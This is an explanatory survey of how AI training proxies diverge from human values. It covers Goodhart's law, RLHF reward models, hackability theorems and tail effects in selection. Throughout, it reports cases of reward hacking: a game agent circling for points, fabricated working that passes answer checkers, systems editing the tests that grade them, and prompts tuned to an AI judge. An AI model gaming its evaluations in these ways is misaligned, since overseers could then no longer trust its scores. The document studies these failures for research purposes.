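# Measuring the Gap Between Proxy Objectives and Human Values, and Why It Persists as Systems Scale

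## What a proxy objective is and what its gap from human values means

A proxy objective is a measurable signal that stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly. Developers use such signals to train AI systems, choose between them and report results. Examples include users' ratings, clicks, the number of tests a program passes, and the score one neural network gives to another's answers. The true objective is what people want from the system, such as sound advice or software that works. A system can score well on the proxy and still fail the true objective, and researchers have been trying to measure this gap for about a decade.

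In most of this work, "human values" means what the people concerned want from a system in a given task, including things nobody thought to write down.

### How systems come to optimise proxies

Many of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions (usually a neural network), acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The rewards are the only information the algorithm has about what the designers intended.

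OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing. The policy instead learned to steer the boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

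The learning itself worked, but circling earned more points than racing. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that it changed which policy was optimal. Designers have a practical reason to take this risk. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward that matches the true task metric exactly is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and hard to learn from. Experts therefore replace sparse rewards with denser ones, which they tend to find by trial and error.

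For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Unlike a game, this setting has no built-in score for a good answer, so developers have to build one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a reward model, a network that outputs a single score, to score the preferred answer higher. Under the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, there is a 73 percent chance that the person prefers A.

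Training then adjusts the policy to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model before this training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution of outputs has moved from another. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimised policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than under the base policy, and it is measured in nats. If a policy stopped giving answers that made up half of the base policy's probability and kept the rest in proportion, each remaining answer would become twice as likely, and the KL divergence would be about 0.69 nats.

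Some developers replace the human raters with another AI model, and the score then misses any flaws that model fails to notice. For code and mathematics, they can use automatic checkers, such as unit tests, which run part of a program on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. Checkers seem harder to exploit than a learned score, but they test only narrow properties of the output. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker of final answers ignores the steps behind them, so a lucky guess with fabricated working gets the same reward as a proof.

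### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The worry predates machine learning, and the British economist Charles Goodhart gave it its best-known form in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper, lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's wording is easier to remember but a little less useful for research, since it suggests that a measure switches from good to bad. Goodhart described a tendency under pressure, so researchers can ask how much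 a regularity collapses under a given amount of pressure.

Campbell's law is closely related. In a 1976 paper, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of his examples is a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors taught undereducated children and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. They taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators where teachers aimed at general competence, so the quality of a measure depends partly on how people use it.

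*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. Garrabrant had sketched them in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, mostly with examples about height and basketball.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that the proxy equal the goal plus random error, because picking the highest proxy value then also picks a large error. Height helps in basketball, but in Garrabrant's example the best player is 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. The effect can be mild. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected goal value is half the proxy value. A candidate who scores 2 is then worth 1 on average, and a candidate who scores 4 is worth 2. The overestimate doubles from 1 to 2, but the higher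 scorer is still the better choice.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the correlation between proxy and goal was observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. According to the essay, extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

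Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example for language models. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal knows what the proxy is and exploits it. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, might lie about their height. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their own data, at some cost, because a prediction model will judge them. With AI, the adversary could be the policy itself. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to act this way, and warned that their results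 might not hold for models strong enough to do so.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the original post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since selecting from a noisy list does not make the relationship between proxy and goal collapse. It is also a good reason to distinguish the mechanisms when interpreting measurements, because a widening gap between proxy and goal does not by itself show whether the goal is improving or falling. Under regressional Goodhart alone, the goal keeps improving while the proxy increasingly overstates it, whereas an extremal failure can make the goal itself fall.

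### What researchers use in place of the true objective

Each of these models treats the goal as a known quantity, but nobody observes it in real tasks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls true reward an idealisation and asks that studies state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle. A study's reference measure is what it uses in place of the true objective, and five such measures are common.

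- A gold reward model. Experimenters declare one reward model to be the truth and train other reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies. Gold scores are cheap, so it is possible to trace the whole course of optimisation. The gold model has its own errors about what people want, and these stay out of sight.
- A simulator's true reward. In a game or simulated task, researchers can write both the proxy and the true reward themselves. For the boat, the true reward might be finishing position. The reference is exact by construction, which leaves open whether the invented pair resembles the pairs that occur in practice.
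- A hidden test. The system sees some of the checks on its work and the researchers keep others back. This suits programming well. It misses whatever both sets of checks leave out, such as whether anyone could maintain the code.
- Better-informed human judgment. People with more time, more expertise or the correct answer in hand judge outputs that ordinary raters have already scored. This is expensive, and experts disagree and have blind spots of their own.
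- A later outcome, for instance whether a patient recovered or a customer's problem stayed solved. Outcomes are often closest to what people care about. They arrive late and have many causes besides the system.

A reference measure is a second proxy that the system did not optimise. Garrabrant's post explains that if the two proxies have independent errors, one can optimise the first and use the second to estimate the true value. If they share errors, the measured gap will be too small. For example, if the raters and the experts both favour confident prose, comparing their judgements will not reveal that bias.

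### Six quantities that people call "the gap"

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the literature as sharing one finding, that the gap widens with pressure. Whether that is right depends on what "gap" means, since at least six quantities have that name or a similar one.

The simplest measure of the gap is the correlation between proxy and true reward on ordinary behaviour, which usually means the outputs of the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses this correlation to describe plausible proxies, and one definition of reward hacking builds on it. The correlation describes the proxy before anyone optimises a policy against it.

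Another quantity, the proxy gap in the strict sense, is the average proxy score minus the average reference score under the same policy. Wahi defines it this way, so a positive gap means the proxy score is higher on average. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which can mislead readers who compare papers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute difference over the situations and actions that a policy reaches, so overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel.

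The fall from the peak is the highest reference score reached during optimisation minus the current score. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the proxy score keeps rising while the reference score falls. Loss against the base policy shows whether people would have been better off without the optimisation.

Regret compares the chosen policy with the best one available. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a quantity of this type, the true reward of a model aligned to the gold reward minus that of a model aligned to the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a policy can fall short of the best without doing harm, so regret cannot distinguish a disappointing system from a damaging one. They set the threshold for damage at the value people would get if nobody deployed an agent. This baseline differs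 from the base policy, which is itself an agent and might do harm.

The last quantity is the rate of rule-breaking, the share of attempts in which a system does something its instructions forbid, such as editing the tests that grade it. It needs no common scale. It does need a clear rule and a reliable way to detect breaches, and it gives a trivial breach the same weight as a serious one. (Theorists also ask a yes-or-no question, whether raising the proxy could ever lower the true reward.)

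An invented example shows how far these can differ. Suppose a base policy scores 0 on both the proxy and the reference measure. After light optimisation, it scores 1.0 on the proxy and 0.8 on the reference. After heavy optimisation, it scores 2.0 on the proxy and 0.5 on the reference. The best available policy would score 1.0 on the reference.

| | Base policy | Light optimisation | Heavy optimisation |
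|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reference score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Proxy minus reference | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Fall from the peak | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Change against the base policy | 0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Regret | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Measured by proxy minus reference, the base policy is perfect and the heavily optimised policy does very badly, but the base policy is the worst of the three when measured by regret. A developer deciding when to stop training should look at the fall from the peak and stop early. Someone choosing only between the base policy and the heavily optimised one should take the heavily optimised one, which is 0.5 better. The table omits correlation because a correlation computed on the base policy's outputs stays the same however long training runs. The averages also don't show how often a policy breaks rules. The heavily optimised policy could have lost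 its 0.3 by padding every answer, which breaks no rule, or by cheating on a few tasks.

Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, instead of rising and then falling, true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on conditions.

The row for proxy minus reference assumes that the two scores share a unit and a zero point, which is rarely true of real data. Reward-model scores come with neither. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every reward-model score changes no prediction but adds 5 to the gap. The unit matters as much. Halving all the proxy scores in the example changes the gap to −0.3 under light optimisation and +0.5 under heavy optimisation, so the proxy now seems to score the lightly optimised policy too low, even though the policies haven't changed.

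Researchers therefore have to normalise both measures before subtracting one from the other. One way is to set the base policy's average to zero on each measure and divide by that measure's standard deviation over the base policy's outputs. Wahi suggests subtracting the base policy's gap from the reported gap, which removes any initial offset, and always reporting both scores separately. The fall from the peak, the change from the base policy and regret use only the reference scale, so rescaling the proxy does not affect them. Subtraction does not work for the boat, which scored 20 percent more points but never finished the race, because points and finishing have no common scale.

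### What "scale" can mean

Whether the gap shrinks or grows "with scale" is ambiguous too, since at least five different things can get larger.

The policy can get larger, with more parameters and computation. A more capable policy might do the task better, but it might also find flaws in the proxy that a weaker one would miss. The reward model can also get larger or learn from more human comparisons, which improves the proxy itself. New commercial models often change the policy, the reward model and the training method at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered by comparing one release with the next.

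Optimisation pressure is how hard developers push the proxy up, whether by training, search or selection. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the base policy is then at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. KL divergence is a convenient common measure of pressure but a poor measure of danger. Wahi notes that a policy may move far in directions where the proxy is accurate, or move only slightly and reach a flaw in the proxy. Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model's weights. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, and the pass rate for rationale alignment rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

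Tasks can get longer, and an agent that works for hours takes many steps that a checker of the final result won't examine. It also has more chances to gain access to the checker itself.

A system's use can also broaden as more people bring it more kinds of requests. This can change how much harm the gap causes even if the policy and the proxy stay the same. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in a test of 1,000, but it will occur about 10,000 times in a billion.

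## Theory: when raising the proxy must lower the true objective

An imperfect proxy is safe if a system can raise it as far as possible without ever lowering the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such proxies almost never exist when the system can choose from every possible policy. The result does not establish how large the harm would be. Other theorists have reached more specific conclusions by assuming more about what people value or about the path training takes.

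### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues compare policies by expected return, the average total reward a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. A pair is trivially unhackable if both rewards rank all policies in the same order, since the proxy is then as good as the true reward, or if one of the rewards gives every policy the same return.

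One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy and the owner's values are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy instead gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

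The second proxy is safe only because the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it could choose at random, it could clean the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time, which on average is worth 1.5 to the owner and scores 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1. Allowing random choices therefore makes the pair hackable, although neither reward has changed.

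Skalse and colleagues prove that randomising has this effect in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their geometric proof represents each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of state and action. Each coordinate is the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of the point. A reward function therefore defines a direction in this space. The return rises at a constant rate in that direction and stays the same at right angles to it.

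Stochastic policies, which can choose among actions at random, fill a solid region. The region lies in a flat subspace, and only the part of each arrow within that subspace matters. If the two arrows point the same way, the rewards order all policies identically, and if one arrow has zero length, that reward gives every policy the same return. In every other case, a policy at a point inside the region can move a little in any direction. Half of these directions raise the proxy, half lower the true reward, and the two halves overlap. Any small step in a direction they share raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

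The width of the wedge is the angle between the arrows. If they are 10 degrees apart, one in 18 of the directions that raise the proxy lower the true reward, and at 90 degrees half of them do. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a solid region, however small, so it still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that act almost deterministically.

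A finite set of policies does help, such as the deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same state. These are isolated points, so most directions in the wedge lead to no available policy. Skalse and colleagues show that one can rotate the true reward's arrow until two policies that used to differ have equal returns, and stop before any pair reverses order. The rotated arrow is then an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if all the points lie on one line. A reward can only rank such points in one order, in the reverse order or all equally.

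The exception for finite policy sets is narrow, because an unhackable proxy can rate unequal policies as equal but cannot reverse their order. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. A simplified proxy could give two of the policies equal returns, but equating three always made all four equal. A neural network on a real computer has finitely many possible settings, so the exception technically applies. However, its policies lie so close together that an unhackable proxy would probably have to be almost identical to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker result, that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. The result does not cover other policies that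 training might pass through along the way.

The problem can remain even with a correct reward if a system plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to this case. If the set of policies contains a solid region, two models of how the world responds to actions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on every pair or one of them gives all policies the same value. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a safe model.

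Hackability is a very strict test, so failing it reveals little about what training will do. A proxy fails if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference in true reward is trivial and training would never produce anything like either policy. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes. The test also counts harmless reversals, where some complicated policy scores badly on the proxy but would achieve a very high true reward. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that later work could count only reversals above a certain size, or weight them by how likely they are to occur in training. The theorem mainly shows that a proxy's closeness to the true reward is not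 enough to prove it safe under unlimited optimisation.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Under stronger assumptions, fully optimising the proxy must lower the true objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person whose utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so once they run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps working until the proxy is as high as it can get.

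If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose one settled above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, which would raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had finished.

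For example, let utility be √x + 2√y and the proxy be √x. The two attributes share a budget of 100, and neither can go below 0. The world starts at x = y = 25, which leaves 50 units unspent. The robot spends these first.

| | x | y | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Budget fully spent | 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 18.7 |
| Utility back to its starting level | 92.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 15 |
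| Proxy at its maximum | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best allocation for the person | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 22.4 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility rises while the budget has slack and starts to fall as soon as the robot takes from y. The decline steepens, and moving the last unit from y to x adds only 0.05 to the proxy but lowers utility by 1.95. The best allocation scores lower on the proxy than the starting point, so stopping at the right moment would avoid the decline but still fall far short of the best outcome.

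Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. The designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four attributes.

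How far utility falls depends on what people need. In the budget example, it stops falling at 10 because losing all of y only removes y's contribution. If utility contained the logarithm of y instead of its square root, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large when two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must have a low enough minimum.

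The result depends mostly on the assumption that attributes compete. This seems realistic for a recommender with limited screen space, but less obvious for a language model, where a more accurate answer may also be more useful. An attribute the proxy omits could rise along with one it includes if the first helps to produce the second. Real training also tends to stop well short of the proxy's maximum. The proxy in the theoretical model gives omitted attributes no weight, whereas a policy that has learned from human text and feedback presumably has some tendency to act well even where nobody is measuring.

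Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for such a tendency. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns on each. It acts partly on the evaluation, with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and partly on the designer's true priorities. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an aspect that the evaluation misses, and puts in strictly less if all aspects respond to effort in the same way. In the budget example with λ at 0.5, the agent would put 50 into y when the ideal is 80, and utility would be 21.2 instead of 22.4. As λ approaches 1, utility approaches the 10 in the table. The size of the distortion depends heavily on λ, which researchers would have to estimate by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

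Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 aspects and 100 tools have at least 5,050, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of them. The shrinking coverage is plausible, but in their model it does not imply worse behaviour. Suppose all aspects matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers one aspect and gives it its true weight. With λ at 0.5, the agent loses about 5 percent of the best attainable quality when there are two aspects and only 0.5 percent when there are 100. The loss shrinks because one measured aspect can draw only a limited amount of effort from the 99 others, which the agent still weighs correctly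 against one another. The problem would grow only if the agent also got worse at the unmeasured aspects, which is an empirical question.

### How the path of training turns

In the budget example, the true objective rises before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why training often produces this pattern. It uses the same space of visit counts, which it calls occupancy measures. Stochastic policies fill a polytope (a solid with flat faces) in this space, and its corners are deterministic policies.

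Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it follows the proxy's arrow, so the true reward also rises if its own arrow is less than 90 degrees away. Eventually the path reaches a face, and no policy lies beyond it. Training then moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

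A two-dimensional example shows when that happens. Suppose the proxy's arrow is 30 degrees from the perpendicular to the face. After the path turns to follow the face, it is 60 degrees from the proxy's arrow, so the proxy still rises, at half its earlier rate. If the true reward's arrow is 40 degrees from the proxy's, on the side away from the path, it is 100 degrees from the path and the true reward falls. If the two arrows were only 20 degrees apart, the true reward's arrow would be 80 degrees from the path and the true reward would keep rising. In this arrangement, the true reward falls if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular. The budget example works the same way, with the budget line as the face.

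In a polytope with many faces, the path turns repeatedly. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. More optimisation pressure is therefore riskier, even though the proxy is no less accurate than at the start.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees, a grid with a cliff, and random ones with up to 512 states. They drew random pairs of rewards and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. Most of the drops seem to have been small. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, the average drop in their follow-up runs was around 0.03 or less, counting runs without a drop as zero. Proxies further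 from the true reward produced larger drops, while the number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3 percent rate comes from random rewards in toy environments and can't be assumed to hold for deployed systems. Engineers choose proxies with some care and replace the ones that fail, which should make drops rarer. They also optimize proxies much harder, and those proxies omit whatever is difficult to measure, a kind of error that random blending does not reproduce.

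The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. A step at an angle α to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos α times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of α + θ to the step, so the true reward falls once α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos α is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved in the space falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest possible rate.

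This rule prevented a drop in every case that Karwowski and colleagues tried, but stopping early sacrificed true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in the random environments to 44 percent in the grid with a cliff. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, but the worst runs lost nearly everything. These losses occur because the rule halts training as soon as any one of the possible true rewards would start to fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. Since only about a fifth of cases showed a drop, a developer who always followed the rule would usually be giving up reward to prevent a drop that wasn't going to happen. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

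It also needs information that developers rarely have. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ, so developers would need a reliable way to estimate the distance between the proxy and a true reward that they cannot write down. They would also need the visit counts. They can compute these exactly in a toy grid, but in a large environment they would have to estimate them from samples, which may take a lot of resources and give noisy results.

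### Limiting change and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting what the robot changes. If it keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy matches the person's utility at those levels, then any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the budget example, the robot would stop at x = 75 with utility at 18.7. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

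Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other suggestion is to update the proxy while the robot works. This fails without a further assumption, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before anyone could react. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to raise named ones. The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses.

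At the start of the budget example, the sensitivity of x is 0.1 and that of y is 0.2, so the person should have named y. The robot would then put the 50 unspent units into y, raising utility to 22.3, and then move 5 units from x to y, raising it to the maximum of 22.4. The two sensitivities are equal at that point, so the person should stop the robot. With more attributes, updating improves on the starting point but may not reach the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it reaches the maximum if the person names the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the robot holds all the others fixed.

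These guarantees require the robot to change the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and to leave the person free to change the proxy. The person must also know which attributes matter most at the margin. This is easier than specifying human values completely, but it may still be too hard for an attribute like community well-being, which the designers in the recommender example left out because they could hardly measure it.

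Karwowski and colleagues combine their stopping rule with updates to the proxy. Training runs until the rule stops it, the designers obtain a better proxy with a smaller bound on its angle from the true reward, and training resumes. They prove that this process ends at the best policy if the bounds shrink to zero. The proof relies on a continuing source of better proxies and correct bounds on their error. Experts might provide both, but they would have to know how large their own errors could be.

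Where no better proxy is available, designers can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward they consider plausible. Karwowski and colleagues show how to do this for all rewards within a given angle of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* does the same for rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. Across its test environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case reward than those from ORPO, which keeps a policy close to a reference policy, as Laidlaw (2025) recommends in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. This approach protects only against rewards in the plausible set. A high correlation on ordinary behaviour does not rule out extremal failures, and how bad they can be depends on the tails of the error distribution.

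## Theory: how errors in the proxy grow under selection

Suppose, as in regressional Goodhart, that each output's proxy score is its true value plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true value, selection widens the proxy gap but true value keeps rising. With other kinds of error, true value can level off or fall, even when the proxy looks just as accurate on ordinary outputs.

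### Normal errors

Let V be the true value, X the error and U = V + X the proxy, where V and X are independent and normal with mean zero. Let k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). V and kU both have covariance Var(V) with U, so V − kU has zero covariance with U. Because the variables are jointly normal, V − kU is therefore independent of U. Its mean is zero at every value of U, so an output that scores u has an expected true value of ku. On average, a share k of any gain in score from selection is true value, and the rest is error.

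If both variances are 1, k is one half. Best-of-n selection then gives these averages:

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True value | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The gap and the true value both nearly triple. Improving the proxy can matter more than drawing more samples. For example, if the error variance were nine times the variance of value, k would be 0.1 and the best of 1,000 samples would have a true value of only about 1.0, slightly less than the best of 10 in the table.

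Decision analysts call the overestimate of a selected option's value the optimizer's curse, and it appears even when the estimate for each option is unbiased. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines it with Goodhart's law and concludes that even weak optimisation for a measure makes missing the real target more likely. Overestimation alone does not imply this, since true value rises in every row of the table.

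Value V and error X may also be correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if their covariance is c, the real share of an extreme proxy gain becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c). This share is negative only if c is below −Var(V). But Var(V) + c is also the covariance between value and proxy, so such a proxy would be negatively correlated with value even before selection. A proxy that helps on ordinary outputs therefore never becomes harmful as long as value and error are jointly normal, and true value can rise and then fall under selection only if they are not.

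### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good, with value 1, and half are worthless, with value 0. We keep only outputs that score above a threshold. The table gives the percentage of kept outputs that are good when the error is normal with standard deviation 1, is exponential with mean 1, or follows a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

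| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 73 | 66 |
| 10 | 99.99 | 73 | 58 |
| 100 | almost 100 | 73 | 51 |

To pass a threshold of 10, a worthless output needs an error above 10 and a good one an error above 9. Under the normal distribution, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly everything that passes is good. Under the power law, it is only 1.4 times as likely, and at higher thresholds value hardly affects which outputs pass. But at a threshold of 2, the power-law proxy does slightly better than the normal one, so a test with mild selection would not reveal the problem.

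*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these patterns hold generally when true value is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows in best-of-n selection, the true value of the selected output rises to its maximum if errors are normal, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and returns to the base policy's average if their tails are heavier. If true value can also be extreme, the outcome depends on its tail too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when value and error both follow power laws and value has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and value among top scorers approaches 1.

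Training with a KL penalty has a further weakness. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If true value is light-tailed, its average under such policies ends up no higher than under the base policy.

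The proof builds a policy that occasionally gives answers with enormous scores. Suppose the probability of a score above t under the base policy is again 1/t³. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 one percent of the time raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the base policy is roughly one percent times the logarithm of how many times more likely those answers have become. The base policy gives them once in a billion attempts, so they are now ten million times more likely, and the exact divergence is 0.15 nats. Picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. If the policy instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With exponential tails, both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats, because an answer that scores a thousand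 times higher is so much rarer that giving it less often no longer reduces the divergence.

True value barely changes, since nearly all answers are the same as before. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out such policies, but training would still have to find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty weight, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might let true value grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a target. In that case, a policy can make its rare exploits more extreme by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall, which barely lowers the average score once the exploits dominate it.

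The same paper also has a theorem for errors that are light-tailed and independent of value. If value has no upper limit, the average value under the best policy for the penalised objective grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero. This holds even if the proxy is very inaccurate.

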